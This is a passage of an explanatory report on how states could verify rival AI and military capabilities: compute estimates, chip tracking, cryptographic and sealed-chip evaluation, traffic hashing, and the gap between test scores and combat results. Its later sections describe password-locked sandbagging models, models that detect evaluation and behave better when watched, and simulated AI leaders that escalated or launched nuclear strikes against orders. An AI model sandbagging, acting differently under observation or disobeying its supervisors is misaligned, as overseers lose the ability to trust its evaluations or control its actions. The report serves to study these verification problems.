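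The calculation assumes that the whole site is used for one training run, but the site may not be used for training at all. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at another site in Inner Mongolia and use them to run models rather than train them. A satellite could measure that site's cooling equally well, but the table's method would then give a large figure for a training run that never took place.

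Analysts can put a rough limit on the length of a training run. A developer who waits can start with better chips and methods, so a very long run is wasteful. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates the longest run worth starting as one divided by the sum of the yearly growth rates of hardware value, algorithmic efficiency and spending. If hardware improves 1.37 times a year, algorithms improve 3 times and spending is flat, the limit is 1 ÷ (ln 1.37 + ln 3), or about eight and a half months, and it is shorter if spending grows.

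A state might accept a slower run to keep it hidden. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s could perform 10²⁷ operations in two years while drawing 32 megawatts, including cooling. That is close to the high figure for Horinger, with less than a fifth of the power. About fifty American industrial sites, such as refineries and steel mills, use enough electricity to mask such a load. Parshall would find smaller clusters by comparing electricity records from different points on the grid, much as a Canadian utility located cannabis growers who were stealing power. This could work well against a private company, but a government hiding its own project could withhold or falsify the records.

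### Why computation is a weak guide to ability

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. If it triples every year, in about two years and three months a training run at the low end of the table could produce a model as capable as one from the high end today. To judge a rival's model, an analyst who knew exactly how much computation was used would therefore still need to know how efficient the rival's methods were. Even that might not be enough, since *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that the field has no strong basis for predicting a model's abilities from what went into it.

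Better methods can come from very small laboratories. The same paper cites a study of two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to produce about half of the models' innovations. Nobody knows of a way to find all clusters that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group that wanted to advance the state of the art would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

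Hidden research may be easier to find through people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that there are roughly tens of thousands of relevant researchers. Intelligence agencies could watch whom a suspected project hires and where it rents chips. Governments could pay whistleblowers and grant their families asylum. A verifier with access to a rival's models could also test them for improvements that the rival's known chips and methods do not explain. As AI systems do more of the research, fewer people will know enough to reveal a secret project.

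A state that steals or downloads a model doesn't have to train one. The weights of Kimi K3 would fit in the memory of about 20 H100 chips. Those chips and their cooling use about as much electricity as 27 American homes. Computing capacity is therefore a better guide to how many copies of a model an army could run at once than to how capable its best model is.

Even as a measure of quantity, computing capacity mixes civilian and military work. Epoch AI often cannot tell who uses a data center, because companies keep their rental agreements secret.

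The link to military effect is weaker still. Léveillé (2019), in *Embrace Open-Source Military Research to Win the AI Competition*, points out that a very accurate target-recognition program may do much worse with the wrong kind of imagery or on the wrong hardware.

### Do public models show what secret ones can do?

Any army with enough chips can run a model whose weights are public, so public models set a minimum for estimates of a rival's AI. Léveillé argued that they also come close to setting a maximum. In a 2017 object-recognition contest, 29 of 38 entries scored above 95 percent, and he thought a secret team was unlikely to do much better, even with government backing. In 2019 OpenAI withheld a model for fear of misuse, and two recent graduates published a similar one within months.

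The contest is weaker evidence than it looks, because when most entries score above 95 percent, a much better system can score only a few points higher. The wider argument was reasonable when researchers published most of their important work, but the leading laboratories now have stronger models than they release, so a public model shows at best what they could build some time ago.

Suppose a laboratory keeps its best model secret for six months. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the laboratory's methods become about 1.7 times as efficient in that time. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, and growth at that rate would add another factor of 1.8. The secret model could then benefit from about three times as much effective computation as the public one. An analyst can allow for this only by guessing how long the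 delay is.

### Counting chips and asking people

If the prover cooperates, a verifier can replace some of these guesses with measurements. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would track chips from the factory rather than search for data centers, because few companies make advanced chips, while many small sites can train a model together. If the host let them in, inspectors could start immediately, counting the chips and installing cameras to show that none left. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, adds sales records from manufacturers and distributors, with spot checks by international inspectors.

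*How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI has used public records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, counted in H100-equivalents, to the companies that own them. Supplies of parts can also limit future growth. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

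Once the verifier knows how many chips there are, it can ask what they have been used for. Suppose a rival has 10,000 H100s at a site and convincingly accounts for 90 percent of their time over 100 days. The remaining 10 percent is 2.4 million chip-hours. At 30 percent of peak speed, that is about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly an eightieth of the middle figure for Horinger. That would be too little for a large secret training run, but it might be enough to fine-tune an existing model for war.

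*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle expose a violation even if the others failed.

| Layer | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which programs and models ran | Needs major research, and some chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Needs research, and the strongest versions need new hardware |
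| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for the chips' activity | Needs research and a secure place to rerun samples of the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Hidden sites and false declarations | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in the official account | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations, without the prover's consent | Already in use |

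The verification layers that rely on people are cheap and familiar, but nobody knows how well they would work. OpenAI listed 287 of its own people as contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 contributors to Gemini, so a large project has many potential witnesses. A government could reduce that number by using a small team and watching it closely. The layers also support one another, because a state that tampered with its chips to fool the technical checks would need engineers to do it, and they might talk.

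The technical layers will take longer. Scher and Thiergart think developers could take less than two years to design and test one device that attaches to existing chips, but expect most methods to need years of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to be in enough chips. Harack and colleagues say states cannot verify rules on data center computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only "limited" verification of AI-enabled weapons, because weapons move around and armies guard their details. All these schemes check declarations under an agreement, so a state that wanted only to measure its rival would first have to persuade the rival to declare something.

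### Factories that could switch

Satellites can show the size of an idle or civilian factory, its roads and vehicles, and any new construction. The factory's energy supply gives a hint about unused capacity. If a plant's grid connection can deliver 40 megawatts and the plant uses 8, it might be able to produce several times as much. The plant might also use so little power because it lost customers or shut down an old furnace it will never use again.

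Visitors can learn more about what a plant could make from its tooling. A traditional car plant has presses and dies shaped for particular parts, so changing the product takes months of visible work. A plant with general-purpose robots could switch much faster by loading a new program and changing the grippers and the frames that hold each part. If engineers have already tested the program and stored the equipment, the plant may look ordinary the day before it starts making drones, with its robots still building cars and drawing the usual amount of power.

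Stocks of parts are harder to explain away, since a carmaker has no normal use for thousands of small propellers. They also limit output. Suppose a plant could assemble 1,000 drones a day and had motors for 60,000 but flight-control boards for only 15,000. It would have to stop after 15 days unless more boards arrived. A verifier would therefore want to find the scarcest part, but the owner could store it in an ordinary warehouse elsewhere.

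The owner would probably want to try out a conversion before relying on it, and the trial might produce scrap, unusual deliveries and test flights. But a successful trial at one plant could prepare many others, because engineers can copy the robots' program to any plant with similar equipment. A verifier who saw one trial would not know how many plants could now convert.

Two states could agree to hold production exercises, in which each converted a plant of the other's choosing to military production for a week while observers counted what it made. Like any demonstration, this would show only the minimum a state could produce. An exercise would also give the owner useful practice and show the observers which suppliers to attack in a war.

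Resident observers could notice things that inspectors on a single visit would miss, such as new tools, extra night shifts or strange deliveries. The nearest American precedent is the country's own nuclear regulator, which has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Under the 1987 treaty, monitors stood at the exits of Soviet and American missile factories, so they saw less than observers on a production line would. Baker and colleagues suggest using tamper-evident cameras in data centers and inspecting the buildings during construction to rule out hidden rooms. Both measures could also work in factories.

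Observers would detect a conversion only once it began. If a plant made 1,000 drones a day and the rival took three weeks to respond, the plant could make 21,000 drones in the meantime. The rival would also need observers at every plant that could convert, and a large industrial country might have thousands.

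## Can cryptography prove what a model can do without revealing it?

A verifier that can only count chips has to guess how good the prover's models are. It could learn more by testing them, but the prover won't hand over its weights, and the verifier won't hand over questions that the prover could train on. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, because each side needs something that the other wants to hide. They also warn that a model's owner may have reason to show examiners one version and use another.

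In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used cryptographic proofs to certify that models with fixed, private weights had reached stated scores. Their test questions were public. Rival states would want to hide the questions too, and this makes the procedure longer.

### From commitment to score

Suppose state A, the prover, wants to convince state B, the verifier, that A's model can find camouflaged missile launchers in satellite images. B has prepared 1,000 images as a test.

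A first commits to its weights by adding a long random number to the file and running both through a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short code. Changing a single weight changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same code, so A can't swap in another model later. The random number stops B from identifying the model by hashing public ones, such as Kimi K3, and looking for a match. In practice, A would cut the file into blocks, hash each block, and then hash the codes together in pairs until one remained. With this structure, called a Merkle tree, A can later reveal one block out of a million and prove it belongs to the file by supplying 20 other codes.

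B then commits to its pictures, the correct answers and the scoring rule, so it can't substitute harder pictures or change the pass mark after seeing the model's results. Because A has already fixed its weights, it can't train the model on the test even if it learns what the pictures show.

Many models use random numbers to choose their answers, and a prover that picked those numbers could repeat the test in private until it got the result it wanted. The two states can pick them jointly instead. Each commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and they add the two together. Neither can steer the total, because each had to choose before seeing the other's number.

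The model then runs, and B receives a result with a proof that the committed model produced it on the committed test. The proof rules out a person or another program supplying the answers. The form of the result determines how much else B learns. An exact score out of 1,000 carries about ten bits of information, while a pass or fail carries one.

Even one bit can be too much if B designs the test to extract it. A test with a single picture of a new type of camouflage would tell B whether that camouflage works. The states would therefore have to agree on a minimum number of pictures per test and a maximum number of tests. A could also ask B to reveal a few randomly chosen pictures afterwards to check that they were of the agreed kind.

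This procedure would address the main weaknesses of a filmed demonstration. But it needs a way to produce the proof, and there are two main candidates.

### Proof by mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof lets the prover run the model on its own computers and convince the verifier that it ran correctly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how. The prover rewrites the model's computation as a huge set of equations. Most of the operations are multiplications and additions, which convert easily. For the others, the prover uses a table of permitted input-output pairs and proves that every pair it used is in the table. It then proves that it knows values for all the intermediate steps that satisfy every equation, without revealing those values.

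One common method, sumcheck, lets the verifier test a claim about the total of a very long list of numbers instead of checking the equations one by one. In each round, the verifier sends a random challenge, and the prover's reply reduces the problem to a list half as long. A claim about a billion numbers takes about 30 rounds. A prover that lied about the total would almost certainly fail, because it can't predict the challenges. The verifier can check a typical proof in milliseconds to seconds.

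The security depends on mathematical assumptions, so neither state has to trust the other's hardware. However, generating the proofs takes a lot of computing time. zkLLM, a prover from 2024, took 803 seconds to produce one proof for a model with 13 billion weights on one GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI. That proof covered a single pass over 2,048 tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. At that rate, a test with 1,000 questions of that length would occupy the GPU for more than nine days.

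Later systems are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a new prover and compares it with FlashProve, which researchers at Anthropic and several partners released in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the aim as letting a company commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it.

| Prover | Weights in the model | Length of text | Time on one GPU | Hides the weights? |
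|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 | Yes |

Some of the improvement comes from newer GPUs. Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents, so a test of 1,000 questions would take 26 hours and cost $64, which is negligible for a government. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each reveals a little about the computation, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. State B could collect that many by setting the test 20 times.

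FlashProve hides the weights, but *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that it needs roughly 71 to 93 times as much GPU time as a normal run over the same text. By default, each proof covers one token, the model's preferred next word fragment. That is enough for a multiple-choice test, and 1,000 questions would take about two and a half hours on one GPU. For longer answers, an optional setting checks every token, but by a looser standard. FlashProve's published results cover texts of only 1,024 tokens, and an AI system that plans an air campaign would have to process far more than that.

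*zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closer to letting an outsider test the model. The auditor chooses a 512-token passage, and the owner proves how well its committed model performs on it. Proving this takes about 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights.

All these proofs need exact whole numbers, but AI chips normally use rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary from one run to the next. Sable and FlashProve therefore convert the model to a whole-number version and prove results about that version. On one text collection, Sable's version of its main model chose the same next token as the original 86.3 percent of the time. On two standard examinations, its versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. These differences are a minor flaw for capability verification, since a state that has proved what the converted model can do could use that model. They are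 more serious for a verifier that wants to know whether the model in the rival's weapons is the one that took the test.

Song tries to solve this by committing to the model as it normally runs and checking a random sample of its operations, with an allowance for rounding. The prototype works on small models. At its default settings, a cheater could avoid detection every time by keeping the faults to just under half of the computation.

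Proofs can take much less computation if the verifier accepts weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the prover commits to a record of the whole run in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens a few paths through it. The method assumes that different models leave recognisably different records. It also reveals the weights along those paths, so a state could allow only a limited number of checks.

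Another drawback of zero-knowledge proofs here is that they protect only the prover's secrets. State A has to run the model, so it has to see State B's test pictures. B could use each test only once, and the pictures would show A which of A's launchers B can photograph and what B thinks a hidden launcher looks like.

### Proof by a sealed chip

A trusted execution environment can keep both sides' secrets. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains that the chip's maker builds a unique secret key into each chip and issues certificates that let outsiders recognise its signatures. As the machine starts, the chip hashes each layer of software, then signs the resulting record. The two states compare the hashes with those of the program they agreed on. If they match, A sends its weights and B sends its test, both encrypted. The chip also encrypts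 what it stores in memory, so the people who run the building can't read the weights or the test.

This is fast enough to use routinely. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report in *Double Blind Evals* that it adds less than 5 percent to the computing required. They also report the first test of this kind in which both the model and the questions were real secrets. The model was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the questions, on topics such as weapons and cyberattacks, came from a reserved set that no model had ever processed. The test ran on an Nvidia H100 in Google's cloud. A 2024 pilot had used GPT-2, an old and tiny model, and five rows of data.

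A model's code can be as secret as its weights, but each side wants to inspect any code that will handle its data. The proposed solution is to let the owner black out parts of the code and have software confirm that the hidden parts use only approved mathematical operations and can't send anything out. The Gemini test did not fully achieve this, because some of Google's code used private operations that nobody outside the company could inspect. AVERI, the non-profit institute that ran the evaluation, accepted the risk. AVERI's staff also read and graded the model's answers, so the answers left the chip and not just a score.

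Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that checked the chip's signature. AVERI could accept that because it had little reason to think Google would cheat. Trask and colleagues say the system is secure as long as the operator and the chip's maker don't conspire, but a government might order them to. A state with the machine in its own building could also take the chip to a laboratory and try to extract the key. If it succeeded, it could sign a record of a test that never took place. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with these chips is that outsiders can't audit the hardware, and rival states would need a way to audit it before relying on it.

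### What each kind of trust costs

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) presents a platform that offers five ways to run a private test, or "private benchmark", and gives timings for three of them. The table gives the results for Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, on a test with 5,153 questions.

| Arrangement | What the two sides must accept | Time per question | Data sent for the whole test |
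|---|---|---|---|
| The model's owner runs the test | The owner sees the questions | Not timed | Not measured |
| The test's owner runs the model | The test's owner gets the weights | Not timed | Not measured |
| A third party runs both | The third party sees everything | 0.053 seconds | 26 gigabytes |
| A trusted execution environment runs both | The chip might have a flaw or a hidden door | 0.054 seconds | 26 gigabytes |
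| The two sides compute jointly on scrambled data | The test is slow, and each side knows the model's design | 12.3 seconds | 199,000 gigabytes |

The last arrangement is secure multi-party computation. The two sides' computers exchange data that looks random, and neither side can work out the other's input. It needs no trusted chip or third party, and the test would take under 18 hours. But the version that Rajore and colleagues timed assumes that both sides follow the instructions faithfully, which rival states have little reason to assume about each other. There are other versions that don't rely on that assumption.

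### Hashing the traffic

When a state proves its model's score, its rival still learns nothing about what the rest of the state's chips are doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, introduced in the opening section as a way to record a data center's traffic, describes how a verifier could check what those chips are doing without reading the data.

Engineers would put a tap on every cable between the AI chips and the outside world. Each tap hashes everything that passes and sends the hashes to the verifier, while the prover keeps the original data. Weeks later, the verifier can pick some of the hashes at random. The prover must load the matching data into a secure facility, where computers confirm that it fits the hashes, rerun the work and report only whether it matches what the prover declared. The prover can't rewrite its records undetected in the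 meantime, because the verifier already has the hashes. Inspectors in Iraq had no such record of the files that Iraqi officials destroyed in 1991.

A simple optical splitter removes the need for a chip that both sides trust. It gives the prover a copy of every signal that goes to the verifier, so the prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The device also has to stop the prover from smuggling out the results of secret work. The prover could hide a message in the timing of data packets or in the arbitrary numbers that label them, so the device evens out the timing and replaces the labels with random numbers that both sides generate by a joint coin flip.

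Nobody has built this device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a demonstration model would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Its lead author, Cankaya, describes a larger system based on the same idea in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That system is meant for rival states that want an arms-control-like agreement. The design depends on guards or cameras to make sure that no cable bypasses the taps. It does not cover data centers that the verifier doesn't know about. Inside a monitored data center, it would make the results of secret work harder to get out, but would not by itself prevent the work.

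### How many checks are enough?

The verifier can't rerun everything that a large data center does, but it doesn't have to. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance that it finds at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose 1 percent of the records are false. Each check has a 99 percent chance of missing a false record, so the chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. This gives the verifier about a 95 percent chance of catching the prover. If only 0.1 percent of the records are false, the verifier needs 3,000 checks for the same chance. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed is three divided by the fraction of records that are false. The total number of records doesn't matter, so a data center with a billion records needs no more checks than one with a million.

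Under the formula, rare violations take many more checks to catch. If the prover needed to falsify only one record in a million, the verifier would have to make about 3 million checks. The formula assumes that the prover can't predict which records the verifier will choose, and that checking a false record always exposes it. If checking exposed a false record only half the time, the verifier would need twice as many checks.

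More checks also raise the chance of falsely accusing an honest state, because rounding can keep a rerun of a model from reproducing its output exactly. If that made one honest record in 1,000 look false, an honest state would have a 95 percent chance of failing at least one of 3,000 checks. The two sides would first have to measure how often innocent mismatches occur and agree on how many to tolerate.

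Random checks could also reduce the computing time that zero-knowledge proofs need. Suppose A's model answers 10,000 questions, and A commits to all the answers before B chooses 300 for A to prove. At zkLLM's speed, proving those 300 takes less than three days on one GPU, compared with 93 days for all 10,000. If A faked 100 answers, it would raise its score by at most one percentage point and have only a 5 percent chance of going undetected.

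### What a valid proof leaves open

If the cryptography and the hardware work, a valid attestation proves to State B only that a model with the committed weights, run by the agreed program, reached the stated score on the committed test.

The proof doesn't show whether A submitted its best model. A could have submitted last year's version, or trained the model to sandbag by answering badly unless the question contained a secret phrase. The proof would be valid in both cases, because the committed model did give those answers. B also can't tell how many other models A has, since a commitment covers only the file A chose to hash. An attestation, like any demonstration, therefore gives B only a lower bound on A's strength.

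The proof also doesn't show where the computation ran. Song notes that such a proof shows that somebody holds a valid record of the computation, but not which chips ran it. A could have rented chips abroad and might not have enough at home to run the model in a war.

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a system of this kind can guarantee where its data came from, but not that the data are correct. B would learn very little from even a perfect proof of a score on badly chosen pictures, and a score on well-chosen ones may still not predict how the model would do in combat. The most informative test would use pictures of B's own hidden launchers, which B doesn't want A to have. B could trust a sealed chip to protect them, or it could use pictures of older launchers and learn less.

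Green and Long doubted that a government would believe a rival who merely announced a secret capability, and an attestation would remove much of that doubt. But it would also tell B that A's model can find launchers, and B might start moving its launchers more often even without knowing how the model finds them.

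## Do certified test results predict performance in combat?

Suppose state B has cryptographic proof that state A's model found 940 of the 1,000 missile launchers hidden in B's test pictures. B is certain of the score, but it wants to know how many of its launchers would survive a war. Armies find it hard to predict combat performance from test results, even for their own weapons. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, finds no sign that the US Defense Department has common measures for predicting how accurate its AI-enabled weapons would be in battle, although some individual programmes have excellent ones.

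### One link in a chain

The certificate covers only how well the model recognises launchers, which is one step in an attack. Suppose A attacks with drones, and 90 percent take off when ordered, half of those get through B's jamming and defences, and 80 percent of the survivors reach the right area in time. The model then recognises 94 percent of the launchers, its certified rate, and 60 percent of its attacks destroy one. Multiplying these figures gives a success rate of about 20 percent per drone. A perfect model would raise that only to about 22 percent. Better protection against jamming would raise it to about 32 percent if it let 80 percent of the drones through instead of half.

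A success rate also depends on the size of the attack. Kuntz cites reports that Israel's Iron Dome stops 90 percent of the missiles fired at the areas it protects, but warns that a large enough attack would overwhelm it. A defence with that success rate and 20 interceptors ready would stop 18 missiles, so two would get through in an attack of 20 and 82 in an attack of 100.

### Dogfights in a simulator and in the air

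DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tested AI pilots in increasingly realistic conditions. In its AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, a program by Heron Systems fought an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", in a simulator and won all five fights. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, the two sides could use only guns. The program stayed within the aircraft's physical limits but did not follow the Air Force training rules that Banger had spent his career obeying, such as the ban on passing within 500 feet of an opponent. Banger never hit the program's aircraft, but he survived longer in each round as he learned how it fought.

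The simulator also gave the program perfect information, which no pilot has in a war. The Next Web (2020) reported another concern that the program might have been exploiting a quirk of the simulation.

In December 2022 AI programs began flying a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 with a safety pilot aboard. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. The opponents and weapons on those flights were simulated. According to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, engineers reprogrammed the AI almost daily over 21 flights, changing more than 100,000 lines of code. The same article reports that in September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, and this time the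 AI kept to the training rules.

The Washington Times (2024) noted that neither DARPA nor the Air Force's research laboratory had disclosed who won. Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems, says that its AI pilot wins 99.9 percent of its engagements, but it sells the software and so has an interest in reporting a high number. A rival that relied on the 2020 simulator result would have been right that AI could learn to dogfight, but it would have had no basis for predicting the result against a real aircraft. The public still has no basis for that prediction.

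The latest tests more closely resemble modern air combat, which usually takes place at long range. In April 2026, AI programs flying the X-62A used a real infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The target was a T-38 training jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). Even if every attempt succeeded, 27 successes are too few to rule out a true failure rate of about 10 percent, and an enemy fighter would try much harder to escape. DARPA has since begun flying AI on F-16s converted from the ordinary fleet (DARPA, 2026). The programme's manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said many hard questions remain about how combat AI would perform in the "extreme fog and friction" of war.

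### High scores and unfinished work

Civilian AI shows the same gap between test scores and useful work, and there is far more published data on it. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement. The score is the share of projects on which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The table compares scores on this index with scores on three other tests, using figures from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for a model it released in November 2026.

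| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.1) | 89.3% | 87.2% | 79.5% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam, with tools) | 74.2% | 67.7% | 57.2% |
| Software engineering (FrontierSWE v2) | 69.9% | 62.3% | 65.5% |
| Paid freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 41.3% | 21.3% | 20.8% |

Opus 5.5 scores two points below Fable 5.2 on a test of operating a computer, but it completes about half as many freelance projects. GPT-6 Astra scores almost eight points below Opus 5.5 on the same test, but it completes almost as many projects. A government that compared two armies' models on the computer test alone could therefore greatly underestimate or overestimate the difference in their usefulness.

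*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why models do better on tests than at useful work. Test designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade and often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do, and developers sometimes train their models for the test. Hong, Burnham and Bye also tried leading models on their own organisation's work, and the best earned 65 percent of the available marks. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that even the two newest leading models fell short of the standard expected of an employee.

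The gap is closing quickly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5 percent when it came out in October 2025. A verifier also cannot assume that longer jobs are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The models could finish digital art in minutes that takes people hours, but they failed to transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

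The same work exposes a problem for tests inside a sealed chip, where a program has to do the grading if only the score is to leave the chip. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to agree with human judges on older models. For two newer models, it reported success rates of about 18 and 19 percent, while human judges found 6 and 8 percent. One model had submitted a picture from an image generator as a view of its 3D design, and a judge had to open the design file to notice. The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so states could use one to see who was ahead, but a certificate based on its scores would have overstated both models' success rates two- or threefold.

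### Playing weak

A state that wants to look weak can deliberately lower its model's test score without changing the weights it has committed to. For the Remote Labor Index, testers gave each model up to 24 hours per project, professional software, a budget of $50 or $150, and a second AI to criticise its drafts. To do this, a state could give the same model one hour and no critic. Ordinary safety measures can also lower scores. Anthropic's public version of Fable 5.2 passes many cybersecurity questions to less capable models, so a certified test of that service would understate what the company itself could do. The verifier and the state being tested therefore have to agree on the software, time and computing power the model is given, as well as on its weights.

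Hiding an ability inside the weights takes more effort, but researchers have done it. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues trained models to conceal chosen knowledge unless the question contained a password, while answering other questions normally. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues found that training such a model on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability. A verifier could ask for the right to train a rival's model this way before a test. The method works best when the verifier already knows what good performance looks like, and it may not know if the rival's model can do something new.

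A model might also underperform without its owner's knowledge because it recognises that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from ordinary use. Given one record of each, the best model would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with about 92 percent for people. According to Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13 percent of conversations in one set of automated tests. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model behaved somewhat worse in some tests, apparently because its good conduct had depended partly on believing that it was being tested.

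That finding concerns behavior rather than skill, and a program that only labels pictures cannot detect that it is being tested. The risk is greater for the general models that armies may use to plan operations or search for software flaws. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares them with malicious software that stays inactive in a security lab's test environment and acts only when it reaches a real target. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers publicly available models, reports that measurement is getting harder even where nobody is hiding anything.

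### Nothing like a neutron count

Fujimoto and Benz argue that these difficulties arise because AI has no equivalent of the physical measurements nuclear inspectors use, so inspectors have no comparable way to foresee a harmful outcome. They cite simulations in which language models played national leaders. All five models in one study escalated crises, sometimes suddenly. In a later study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not prevent this. Nobody can yet verify that a model would behave differently in a real crisis.

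The neutron detector used under the 1987 treaty identified a missile's type but did not show how well the missile would work. A hash can similarly identify an AI model's file, and does so more exactly than neutrons identify a warhead. But once analysts know a missile's type, they can use physics and past test flights to estimate how far it can go and what it can destroy. They could not estimate an AI model's performance this way, even if they knew the rival's exact weights.

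Fujimoto and Benz suggest computing power as a possible substitute for test results. They suspect that it predicts dangerous abilities more reliably in military AI than in AI generally, and they propose experiments to test this. If they are right, counting chips would come closer to a physical measurement of strength.

### Drones against a live enemy

The war in Ukraine is the best available test of AI weapons against an enemy who is trying to defeat them. Both armies use huge numbers of small attack drones that pilots steer using video from an onboard camera. The radio link often fails near the target, where the ground blocks the signal and jamming is strongest. In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body, estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's camera-steered drones failed to reach their targets. Jakub Jajcay,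 who served in a drone unit in Ukraine, put his unit's hit rate at 43 percent of flights. The rate fell to between 20 and 30 percent when he included missions the unit had to refuse because of weather, faults or jamming.

AI can take over for the last part of a drone's flight by locking on to the target and steering towards it without the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that this raised success rates from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. At 15 percent, an army needs nearly seven drones for each hit on average, and at 75 percent it needs fewer than two. Makers of such software have an incentive to quote its best results, so the usual gain may be smaller. But even a much smaller gain would matter, and a test of recognition would have missed it, because the software helps by working after the pilot can no longer see, even if it recognises tanks no better than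 the pilot does.

Success rates also fall when the enemy responds. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite signals, hit its targets 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming, the rate was 6 percent. Excalibur is not an AI weapon, and a drone that steers by camera doesn't need satellite signals, but an enemy can counter such a drone with smoke, nets and decoys.

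*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* revives an argument that the computer scientist David Parnas made in the 1980s about American missile defence. Parnas said the software would have to rely on assumptions about enemy weapons, which the enemy could change on the day of battle. Armies normally repair software in the field after such surprises, and in the Vietnam War programmers left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A nuclear attack would be over in 30 to 90 minutes, too soon for repairs. In a long war like Ukraine's, engineers have time to make repairs, so an important part of an army's strength is how quickly they can respond. A single test of a fixed model doesn't measure that speed, however well certified the test is.

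### Armies on paper

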